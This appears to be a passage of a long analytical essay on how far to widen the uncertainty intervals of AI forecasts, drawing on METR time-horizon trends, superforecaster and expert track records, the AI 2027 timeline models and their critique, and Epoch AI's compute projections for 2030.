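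These results matter because forecasters often use time horizons to predict when AI could take over AI research, which involves both kinds of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. A forecaster who triples the interval around the 110-day doubling time allows for another trend break in software tasks, but still assumes that progress on software tasks measures progress on research. That assumption needs its own error estimate, and for some kinds of work there is nothing yet to base one on. For example, METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, so there is no trend to extrapolate for that task.

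## Expert forecasts of AI progress and arrival dates

Forecasters rely on judgement even when they have a trend to extend, because someone must choose the curve, guess how much AI will speed up its own development, and decide what level of ability counts as arrival. People have a poor record of judging ranges. In the experiments that Hammitt and Shlyakhter compared with the physics data, 20% to 45% of true values fell outside ranges that people were 98% sure contained them.

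Professionals don't necessarily do better. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) analysed 63,130 probability estimates by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

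Friedman scored the officials with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. They gave higher chances to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Moving every answer closer to 50% would have improved 96% of their scores.

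These were quick survey answers, and Friedman treats them as evidence about intuition rather than considered analysis. More careful forecasters do better. In the Good Judgment Project, which collected nearly a million forecasts of world events from volunteers, events given a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. A study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident. Treating these records as the coverage of intervals is only a loose analogy, but it lets us apply the simple coverage formula, which gives a widening factor of 1.8 to 3.1 for the laboratory ranges, 2.1 for the officials and 1.4 for the Good Judgment Project.

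Friedman gave a random half of some groups a text, about two minutes long, explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their scores averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. The text contained nothing about the subjects of the questions, so it worked much as a widening factor does. The correction was too small, since the average score was still worse than 0.25.

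Friedman also found that people tend to overestimate the chance that a statement is true. For example, half of the participants estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. People find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. Someone asked for the chance that AI will replace human researchers before 2029 may therefore give too high a figure, and should also be asked for the chance that it won't.

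### AI forecasts that have come due

Early AI forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had poor coverage. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that the outcome fell between the forecast's 25th and 75th percentiles in only 2 of 16 questions, when about 8 would be expected from calibrated forecasts. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would do this badly about once in 480 attempts. The coverage formula implies widening the ranges by a factor of 4.3, though the sample is very small. Both questions with outcomes inside the range were about how many papers researchers would publish on some topic, which is probably easier to extrapolate than machine performance.

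In the best-known early miss, forecasters underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores a year ahead. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was about 50%.

A larger test began in 2022, when 169 people took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were domain experts and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions. By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had come due, including four about AI capabilities. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

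| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four errors were in the same direction, but four is a small sample. If each figure is the probability a group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, a calibrated group would have about a 13% chance of doing at least as badly as the experts and a 0.8% chance of doing at least as badly as the superforecasters, using Fisher's method for combining results. The evidence of miscalibration is weaker than this calculation implies, because Fisher's method assumes the results are independent and all four came from improvements in the same kind of model.

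The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. This makes it unlikely that the AI errors came from a general reluctance to expect change. The tournament also didn't show that judgement beats simple methods. Individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and the median of their forecasts didn't clearly beat it.

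In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra set the median higher in case the faster recent pace continued. In an informal poll in late 2025, about a dozen METR staff gave similar forecasts, with an average chance of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours and 29% that it would pass 32.

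By March, Cotra thought the January forecast was far too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. But METR's November figure, which Faisal gives as about a working week, is close to the 80th percentile of the January forecast. If a working week is 40 hours, the normalised error is 0.9. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months until the end of December, it will reach about 52 hours and the error will be 1.3. A calibrated forecaster should miss by at least that much on the low side about one time in ten.

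The January forecast was therefore too low by an unremarkable amount, and the March revision probably went too far. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks in between. A rise from 12 hours in February to 40 in November would be only 1.7 doublings in nine months, too few for a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the new tasks may have lowered the estimates for recent models. Cotra's March guess was also for what METR would find if it could measure such long tasks properly.

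A forecast made earlier in 2026 was also low. It put the time horizon for tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning at 7 minutes by 2028, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. That estimate is rough. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the analysis had to add ten imaginary ones, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assume that the model would fail them all.

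Forecasters who expected the most from AI have tended to overestimate its progress. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described superhuman AI arriving in 2027 and included measurable predictions for 2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on those measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. ryan_greenblatt had seen good arguments that time horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but progress was slower. *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects and checks public predictions, found that most of those about 2025 had overestimated progress. It also warns of a selection effect, because people who expect impressive advances are more likely to make notable near-term predictions.

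### Whether to shift the forecast as well

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low, and so have extrapolations of time horizons since 2024. This gives some reason to move the centre of such forecasts towards faster progress, but the direction of the errors depends heavily on who made the forecast. A correction based on superforecasters' 2022 forecasts would make the *AI 2027* predictions for 2025 less accurate.

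The direction of forecast errors can also reverse quickly, as it did for the energy projections. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project found that reality was running behind its scenario. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. These are different measures, but slowing every prediction after the first finding would have made the forecast of AI's contribution less accurate, judging by the November estimate.

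AI experts' older forecasts of particular milestones support the same conclusion. Those that had come due had a Brier score of 0.21. Moving every date earlier by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.29, and moving every date later by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.26. As with the energy projections, a shift is justified only by a known cause that will continue. Software tasks have a plausible one, since developers now train models on work that computers can check. There is much less reason to apply the same shift to research judgement or to jobs in general.

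### Testing a date before it arrives

Nobody can score a forecast for 2030 yet, but we can look at how it has changed. A coherent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, so they cannot expect to revise it in a particular direction. Someone who says 30% today and expects to say 40% next month should say 40% now.

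In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this into a test. Let $p_t$ be the probability at time $t$, and measure the uncertainty by $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Then

$$E\big[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\big]=p_t(1-p_t)-E\big[p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\big]$$

On average, the squared movement in a forecaster's probabilities equals the fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). Suppose a forecaster at 50% expects news that will move the probability to 80% or 20%, with equal chances. The squared movement is 0.09 either way, and the uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16.

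Suppose another forecaster goes from 50% to 80%, down to 40% and back up to 70%. The squared movements add up to 0.34, but the uncertainty has fallen by only 0.04. A coherent forecaster who starts at 50% should average 0.25 of total squared movement over the life of the question. One path like this can happen by chance. If a forecaster's probabilities regularly move this much, either they are overconfident or the forecaster is overreacting to news.

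A single large revision is also informative, because a coherent forecaster has at most a $q/p$ chance of ever raising a probability from $q$ to $p$. Otherwise the event's probability would have been higher than $q$ to begin with. Someone who starts at 10% should reach 60% at most one time in six.

For dates, the equivalent rule uses the average date $\mu$ and the variance $V$ (the square of the standard deviation):

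$$E\big[(\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t)^2\big]=V_t-E\big[V_{t+1}\big]$$

A forecast's variance limits how far its date should be expected to move as it is revised. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. For that three-year move to be an ordinary revision of one standard deviation, the earlier distribution needed a standard deviation of three years, or an 80% interval of about 2027 to 2035. Anyone who put a much narrower range around 2031 should conclude that it was too narrow, even though the new date may also be wrong. This calculation treats the published dates as means, but most forecasters publish medians of distributions with a long tail of late dates.

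The AI Futures Project's November revision is harder to judge this way. Daniel Kokotajlo had put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%, and a single move from exactly 50% satisfies the identity whatever the new probability is, so the test can't detect a problem with his revision. The test is stricter for colleagues who had given early dates a low probability and now think 2027 is likely.

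The group's own model provides better evidence. Less than three months before the revision, even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now estimate that AI is speeding up progress by at least that much. On Shlyakhter's curve for physical measurements, tail outcomes with a stated chance of 4% happen about 15% of the time, so this miss was surprising but not extraordinary.

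The 1.7 is itself uncertain. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Applying the 80% on a logarithmic scale to the ends of that range gives a speed-up from AI of 1.2 to 2.4 times. At the lower end, there would be little to explain. Outsiders can't narrow the range much, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Forecasters should update less on a noisy measurement than on a precise one, and it isn't clear that the group allowed enough for this.

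Other forecasters still expect much later dates. In a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

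The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives even later dates. In its June 2026 update, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047 for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. This milestone is broad, since the date depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches that level. The panel also answered in April and May, before the results that changed many minds in the autumn.

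Definitions and timing therefore explain only part of the disagreement. Giving equal weight to two forecasters with average dates of 2027 and 2040 produces a standard deviation of at least 6.5 years, even if each forecaster is certain. Widening a narrow range around 2027 would not reproduce that distribution, because nearly all of the extra uncertainty is on the late side.

### How timeline models treat their own errors

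The *AI 2027* scenario rested partly on a simulation of when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One version starts from the 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes at the time, and extends it to a threshold. Eli Lifland set the threshold at ten years of work and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. The simulation runs many times, drawing most of its inputs at random from distributions, and produces a wide range of dates.

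The critique by titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, written by a pseudonymous computational physicist, points out that the team gave no uncertainty at all to two of those inputs. One was the starting horizon, which matters little here, and the other was the rate of acceleration. In about 40% of the runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, the time needed for $n$ doublings is

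$$t_n=T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $T_0/\alpha$. With the team's central values of 4.5 months for $T_0$ and 10% for $\alpha$, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting point or threshold. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date in the simulation was still mid-2026.

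The date of the infinity depends as much on $\alpha$ as on $T_0$. With $\alpha$ fixed, the team's 80% interval for $T_0$, from 2.5 to 9 months, puts the date between 25 and 90 months from the start. If $\alpha$ is also uncertain, by a factor of two in each direction with 80% probability, the interval runs from about 18 to 122 months, which is about 1.5 times as wide on a logarithmic scale.

titotal also ran the model backwards, a check that the team had not made. The formula for how much AI speeds up research implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools over that period was 3% to 30%.

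To show how little the data constrained the answer, titotal drew six curves through them, each with a plausible story, and endorsed none. The table gives the dates at which they reach the two thresholds:

| Curve | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's central values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
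| Steady doubling at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run steady doubling | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The first two curves have already failed, since METR's November figure is well short of even the lower threshold. The third has followed METR's later figures most closely, but in mid-2025 it was only one of several reasonable possibilities, and the data available then gave no reason to prefer it.

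The team preferred a second version of the simulation, which first estimates when models will reach top human scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, and then adds time for a series of remaining gaps. titotal found that the code never used the curve the team had fitted to the RE-Bench scores, and instead used ranges the forecasters had entered themselves. This was poorly documented, and Lifland agreed to correct the description, but using the forecasters' ranges may not have made the forecast worse. The fitted curve gave an 80% interval about a year wide, while Lifland's own range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland's wider range was more sensible because S-shaped curves predict their own ceilings badly.

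Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication, accepted several points and disagreed with titotal about method. An updated model allowed for uncertainty in $\alpha$ and pushed back Lifland's dates by about two years, to a median of 2030 in the preferred version. titotal still objected that the data did not support the extra complexity, and concluded that even the wide distributions in *AI 2027* were "severe underestimates of the uncertainty involved".

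The revisions since then give that view some support. By November 2026 Lifland thought that a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than a superhuman coder, would probably arrive in 2027. His forecast had therefore moved two years later and then at least three years earlier. In the variance budget, these moves use up 4 + 9 = 13 squared years. If the original distribution had a standard deviation of four years (a variance of 16), a coherent forecaster would on average have a standard deviation of only about 1.7 years left. If it had a standard deviation of two or three years, the moves would have used up more than the original variance.

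The team's final forecast was its "all things considered" one, which subjectively adjusts the simulation's output for factors outside the model, such as geopolitics and the economy, and is wider than that output. titotal set this forecast aside because the team had explained so little about it. Applying a widening factor meant for raw model output to the adjusted forecast would widen it a second time. Because the adjusted forecast is a judgement, the record of other people's judgements is a better guide to how far to trust it.

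The November update also separates the two. Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their existing simulation in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027.

That last figure deserves the least weight. Even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%, so the filter keeps a small and unusual set of runs, which may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. When the group also required the runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no strong conclusion, so the forecast still depends on a structure they know is wrong somewhere. The simple extrapolations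 add little independent support, because several start from the same estimate of recent progress.

The group's final forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. A distribution over actual dates has to include the chance of such a slowdown, which can only move probability towards later years.

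## How wide AI intervals become under each correction

An analyst who wants to correct an AI forecast has to choose a record of past errors to borrow from, and also which part of the forecast to correct. Both choices matter more than the arithmetic, which is the same every time:

1. Write down the stated interval and the probability it is meant to have.
2. List the sources of error that it already includes.
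3. Choose a reference class and look up its widening factor.
4. Multiply the interval's half-width by that factor on a logarithmic scale.
5. Cut off values that cannot happen.
6. Publish the result next to the original interval and the factor.

### Five more doublings of the time horizon

Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 3.6 months in November 2026. If that pace holds for five more doublings, the horizon would grow 32-fold in 18 months, from about one working week to nearly eight working months by around May 2028. If the doubling time is also known to within a factor of 1.2 either way with 95% probability, the same precision METR claimed for its 2025 interval, then the stated range for those five doublings is 15 to 21.6 months.

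If this interval comes from resampling, as METR's did in 2025, it covers little more than chance variation in which tasks were sampled. It leaves out the choice of curve, any later change in the growth rate and errors in the starting level. An error that inflates every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect a forecast of METR's plot, but it matters for a forecast of when AI can do real eight-month jobs. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in every horizon, which is 1.2 doublings, or 4.3 months at this pace.

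The two default widening factors are 2.0, from physical measurements, and 4.1, from population projections. On a logarithmic scale, widening an interval that spans a factor of 1.2 either way means raising 1.2 to the power of the widening factor. The interval then spans a factor of 1.44 either way with the physics default ($1.2^{2.0}$) and 2.11 with the population default ($1.2^{4.1}$).

| Correction | Months until five more doublings | Dates, counting from November 2026 |
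|---|---|---|
| None | 15 to 21.6 | February to September 2028 |
| Factor 2.0 | 12.5 to 26 | December 2027 to January 2029 |
| Factor 4.1 | 8.5 to 38 | August 2027 to January 2030 |

These are 95% intervals. The stated 80% interval is 16 to 20 months. Widening it by the corresponding factors for 80% intervals, 1.8 and 3.3, gives about 14.5 to 22 months and 12 to 27 months.

The trend's doubling time fell from about 7 months to 3.6 within two years, a factor of 1.94. An interval of a factor of 1.44 either way would have missed that change, while a factor of 2.11 would have covered it. One case can't establish that 2.11 is the right factor, especially a case that became famous because the miss was so big.

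The early end of these intervals needs little truncation, because the logarithmic scale already rules out negative times. On the ordinary scale, a factor above 6 would have put the early end before the date of the forecast. None of the intervals allows for the horizon levelling off before it has grown 32-fold. Anyone who thinks there is even a 3% chance of that has no finite upper end for a 95% interval, and should state that chance separately.

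### The same forecast with Farmer and Lafond's formula

The random-walk interval of Farmer and Lafond doesn't start from a stated range at all. It needs the typical size $K$ of a yearly shock, the number $m$ of yearly changes behind the growth rate, and the carry-over $\theta$ from one year's shock to the next. For a forecast $\tau$ years ahead, the full version of their variance is

$$K^2\left[A+\frac{2\theta}{1+\theta^2}\left(A-\frac{A}{m}-1\right)\right]$$

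where $A=\tau+\tau^2/m$ comes from their simple formula and $\theta=0.63$. A doubling time of 3.6 months is 3.33 doublings a year, and it rests on roughly three years of data, so $m=3$.

$K$ is hard to estimate. The horizon grew by about two doublings a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 3.6 doublings in the year to Claude Opus 4.6, and by about 2.2 doublings a year since then, although METR changed its tasks in the last period. The spread of those rates is a little under one doubling a year, so one is a reasonable round value for $K$. With that value, the standard deviation at 18 months is 1.64 doublings, and the horizon would have grown by 5 ± 3.2 doublings, or from 3.4-fold to about 300-fold.

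Five doublings enters the 95% range after 11 months and leaves it after 41, so the interval runs from October 2027 to April 2030. Widening the stated interval by a factor of about 3.7 would give the same width. The formula's result is therefore much closer to the population factor than to the physics factor, although it uses no data on population, energy or people's overconfidence.

This interval is still too narrow, because it treats $K$ as known. Three yearly changes are too few to estimate $K$ well, and the Student-t correction for $m=3$ would more than double the interval for the level. $K$ can instead be estimated from Farmer and Lafond's finding that faster technologies are also more volatile. Their fitted line gives $K=2.6$ doublings a year for this growth rate. The interval then starts before eight months and has no upper end, because the uncertainty about the growth rate becomes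 larger than the growth itself. But this estimate extends the line to a rate nearly three times that of DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in their data, and there is no particular reason to believe the line holds there.

A forecaster who uses Farmer and Lafond's formula and then adds an allowance for trend breaks counts ordinary breaks twice. Some of the 53 technologies in the backtest had clear breaks in their trends, and Farmer and Lafond kept them in, so the backtest errors already include ordinary breaks.

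### Training compute in 2030

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown 4.8-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4.1 to 5.6. Converted to 95%, the interval is about 4.0 to 5.8, which is again a factor of 1.2 in either direction.

Grok 4's training run, in mid-2025, used about $5\times10^{26}$ operations. Five more years of 4.8-fold annual growth would bring the largest run to about $1.3\times10^{30}$ in mid-2030. The growth rate compounds over those five years, so a factor of 1.2 uncertainty in the rate becomes a factor of 2.5 in the result.

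The interval covers uncertainty about the size of a constant slope. It leaves out any change in the slope, and the same analysis gives a reason to expect one. Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI calculated how much compute each developer's cluster could deliver in a full year, and found that this has grown only 3.2-fold a year (2.3 to 4.3). If both trends continue, training compute would reach that one-year limit in March 2029, with a 90% interval of February 2028 to November 2030. A developer would then have to train a single model for more than a year to stay on trend.

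The cause and direction of this slowdown are known, which justifies moving the central projection. If growth falls to 3.2-fold a year in March 2029, the central projection for mid-2030 drops from $1.3\times10^{30}$ to about $7\times10^{29}$. That is close to the projection in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when it was written.

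Energy projections look like the better reference class for this forecast, because compute depends on investors' willingness to pay, factories that take years to build, and governments' export rules, none of which resembles a hidden fault in an instrument. The population factor of 4.1 is close to the energy factor of 4.6. The history of compute trends also supports a large factor. Growth in the largest runs fell after 2018 from 11.5-fold a year to about 5-fold, a ratio of 2.3. Growth in chip sales fell from about 6-fold in 2023 to 2.5-fold, a ratio of 2.4. Both ratios are slightly outside even the band widened by 4.1, which allows a ratio of 2.14.

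| Correction | Growth a year | Largest run in mid-2030, centred on $7\times10^{29}$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 to 5.8 | $3\times10^{29}$ to $2\times10^{30}$ |
| Factor 2.0 | 3.3 to 7.0 | $1\times10^{29}$ to $5\times10^{30}$ |
| Factor 4.1 | 2.2 to 10.3 | $2\times10^{28}$ to $3\times10^{31}$ |

The upper end of the last row is not credible. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that manufacturers could supply enough chips for a training run of $9\times10^{29}$ operations, with a range from $10^{29}$ to $5\times10^{30}$. Electricity is a similar constraint. Epoch AI expects the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. If those runs are near the central projection, one 45 times larger would need 180 to 720 gigawatts at the same efficiency and length. The whole United States uses roughly 500 gigawatts on average.

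Cutting the distribution off at $5\times10^{30}$ removes about 11% of the probability. After rescaling the rest, the 95% interval is roughly $1.4\times10^{28}$ to $4\times10^{30}$. The factor of 2.0 gives almost the same upper end, so once there is a ceiling, the choice between the physics and energy corrections mainly affects the lower end, where they differ by a factor of nearly ten. That choice depends on whether growth in training spending could slow to roughly doubling each year. That growth has already slowed sharply twice, so the wider interval seems right.

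The chip estimate itself should not be widened. It combines separate uncertainties about packaging, memory and the share of chips that go to training, and it already spans a factor of 50. Widening it by a factor of 4.1 would lower its bottom end to $2\times10^{26}$, which would mean that the chip supply of 2030 might not be enough for a training run that xAI completed in 2025.

### Forecasts that are already wide

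Double counting is clearest in forecasts of arrival dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces a 2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030, four years away, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050, or about 1 to 25 years away. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, but the shape of this forecast is typical of careful ones.

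An interval of 1 to 25 years with a median of 4 years extends down from the median by a factor of 4 and up by a factor of 6.25. The physics curve gives a correction factor of 1.8 for an 80% interval. Multiplying both distances by 1.8 on a logarithmic scale would widen the range to between four months and 108 years. The population factor of 3.3 would widen it to between 15 days and about 1,700 years. However, there is no evidence that a forecaster who says "1 to 25 years" is overconfident in this way. The factors come from the records of people who published narrow ranges, and a forecaster who has allowed for those records has already applied the correction.

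Scenarios can also lead to double counting, though less visibly. Epoch AI has projected how many models will pass $10^{26}$ training operations by 2030 under median, conservative and aggressive scenarios. Each scenario has its own 80% interval, which reflects only uncertainty about the inputs that all three share, namely the price-performance of hardware, the length of training runs and how compute is distributed over models. The gaps between the scenarios reflect the remaining uncertainty. A reader who widened each interval by a factor drawn from total errors and kept all three scenarios would count that remaining uncertainty twice.

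It is better to correct only the inputs whose ranges are too narrow. For example, a simple timeline counts how many times the time horizon must double before AI can do the work of an AI researcher. *AI 2027*'s forecasters put the required horizon at tasks of a month and a half (Nikola Jurkovic) and ten years (Eli Lifland), which are 2.6 and 9 doublings up from a working week. If that range is treated as an 80% interval and the doubling time is 3.6 months, known to within a factor of 1.2, the central estimate is 17.5 months.

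| What is widened | 80% interval in months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4 to 33 |
| Doubling time only, by 2.0 | 9.1 to 34 |
| Doubling time only, by 4.1 | 8.0 to 38 |
| The whole forecast, by 3.3 | 2.2 to 137 |

Correcting the doubling time barely changes the result, because most of the uncertainty is about the threshold. A forecaster would do better to spend the next month working out what the threshold should be than improving the fit to METR's data. Widening the whole forecast would have hidden where the uncertainty comes from and also put a 10% chance on AI replacing researchers within ten weeks.

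The threshold has no default widening factor because it is a judgement about which tasks make up research, and no one has a record of past errors in such judgements. If Naam is right that horizons on real work inside AI companies are about 33 times shorter than the benchmark implies, the threshold is five doublings further away than either forecaster thought. That would double the central estimate to about 35 months. Anyone who accepts this argument should raise the threshold rather than widen the interval symmetrically, which would add as much probability to earlier dates as to later ones.

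### Which record to borrow from

The choice between 2.0 and 4.1 is a choice of reference class, and there are decent arguments for both.

The physics record is a natural guide for the time horizon of one existing model, because METR measures horizons much as a physics laboratory would. METR runs each task six times, checks the runs for cheating, and publishes corrections when it finds mistakes. In one way the physics record is too pessimistic, because METR's intervals for single models are already very wide and the results of its many alternative analyses mostly fell inside them.

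The physics factor is probably too small for a trend, though, because a trend can speed up partway through the forecast, unlike a physical constant. Shlyakhter had the same difficulty with sea-level rise, for which there was no record of past predictions. He used $u=1$ as a lower estimate of the unsuspected uncertainty, which raised the chance of a rise above 150 cm by 2050 from about 5 in a million to 1.8%. It seems right to treat the physics factor as a minimum for AI trends too, rather than as the best estimate.

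Energy and population have the advantage that the quantities being forecast change over time, as AI progress does. Policy, prices and new technology pushed American energy use away from the projections, and similar causes affect AI development. But the correction factors are large partly because the agencies' ranges were narrow, and those ranges never came with a stated probability. An AI forecaster who publishes a real 95% interval may not need the same correction. The technology backtests don't have this problem because they use no stated ranges, and they still gave an equivalent factor of 3.7 for the time-horizon forecast.

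AI also has features that none of the records share, including how little data there is. When METR reported in 2025 that progress might have sped up, only six data points drove the estimate, according to *METR Time Horizons*. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes sweeping conclusions about AI that rested on just 14 samples. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks between two and four hours, which lowered the fitted curve. With so few tasks, a company that trained its model on a handful of similar problems could change the result substantially.

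Fast measurement, by contrast, reduces the need for wide intervals. METR needs one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and new models arrive every few months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, half a year is enough to tell whether a time-horizon forecast is going badly wrong. EIA had to wait ten years to learn the same about a ten-year projection. Someone who can revise the forecast every quarter needs a wide interval much less than someone who must commit now to a decision whose benefits arrive in 2030.

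But fast progress may also make a short forecast as uncertain as a much longer one in a slower field. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon changes as much in one year, on a logarithmic scale, as the price of solar modules did in 23 years. If errors grow with the amount of progress rather than with calendar time, as Farmer and Lafond's relation between speed and volatility suggests, an 18-month AI forecast is more like a solar forecast 35 years ahead. AI's record is too short to settle the question, which is why the two ways of choosing $K$ above differ.

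The last feature is feedback, since AI now does part of the work that improves AI. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has been about twice as fast as before, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model to work out what this implies. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on algorithms, so if only the algorithms sped up, they must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra gets a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Because new ideas get harder to find, the labour speed-up would now have to be around 10 times to keep up the pace. Anthropic staff informally reported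 about 12 times.

The chain magnifies the uncertainty in its first number. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the acceleration as roughly 1.3 to 3. If algorithms account for 60% of normal progress, which is within Cotra's assumptions, the labour speed-up runs from about 2 to 19 before any allowance for ideas getting harder. METR's range was a judgement that already allowed for several plausible interpretations of the evidence, and widening it by a factor of 2.0 would take the low end below 1, meaning that progress had slowed. So this is another input to carry through without widening.

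Feedback from AI doing AI research adds a different kind of error, because the doubling time itself can change. Starting from a doubling time of 3.6 months, five doublings would take 14.7 months if each took 10% less time than the one before, and 22 months if each took 10% more. That spread is about as wide as the stated interval of 15 to 21.6 months. Ten doublings would take 23 months in the first case and 57 in the second, compared with 36 at a steady rate. None of the reference classes contains a technology that did much of its own research, so an interval from any of them is probably too narrow a few years out, mainly because its early end is too late.

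The feedback may not be strong enough to matter this much. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits it into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings changed Davidson's view of the first link a lot but of the second only a little, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress later, although it has not prevented a doubling of speed so far. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, which would tie progress to compute growth. A forecaster can account for both possibilities by giving some probability to a curve that speeds up and some to one held back by compute.

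For these trends, the correction based on physics seems to be a sensible minimum, and the correction based on quantities that change over time seems to be a better default for forecasts more than a year ahead. The widening factor should be smaller if the interval already allows for changes in growth.

### Whether one-sided misses call for a shift

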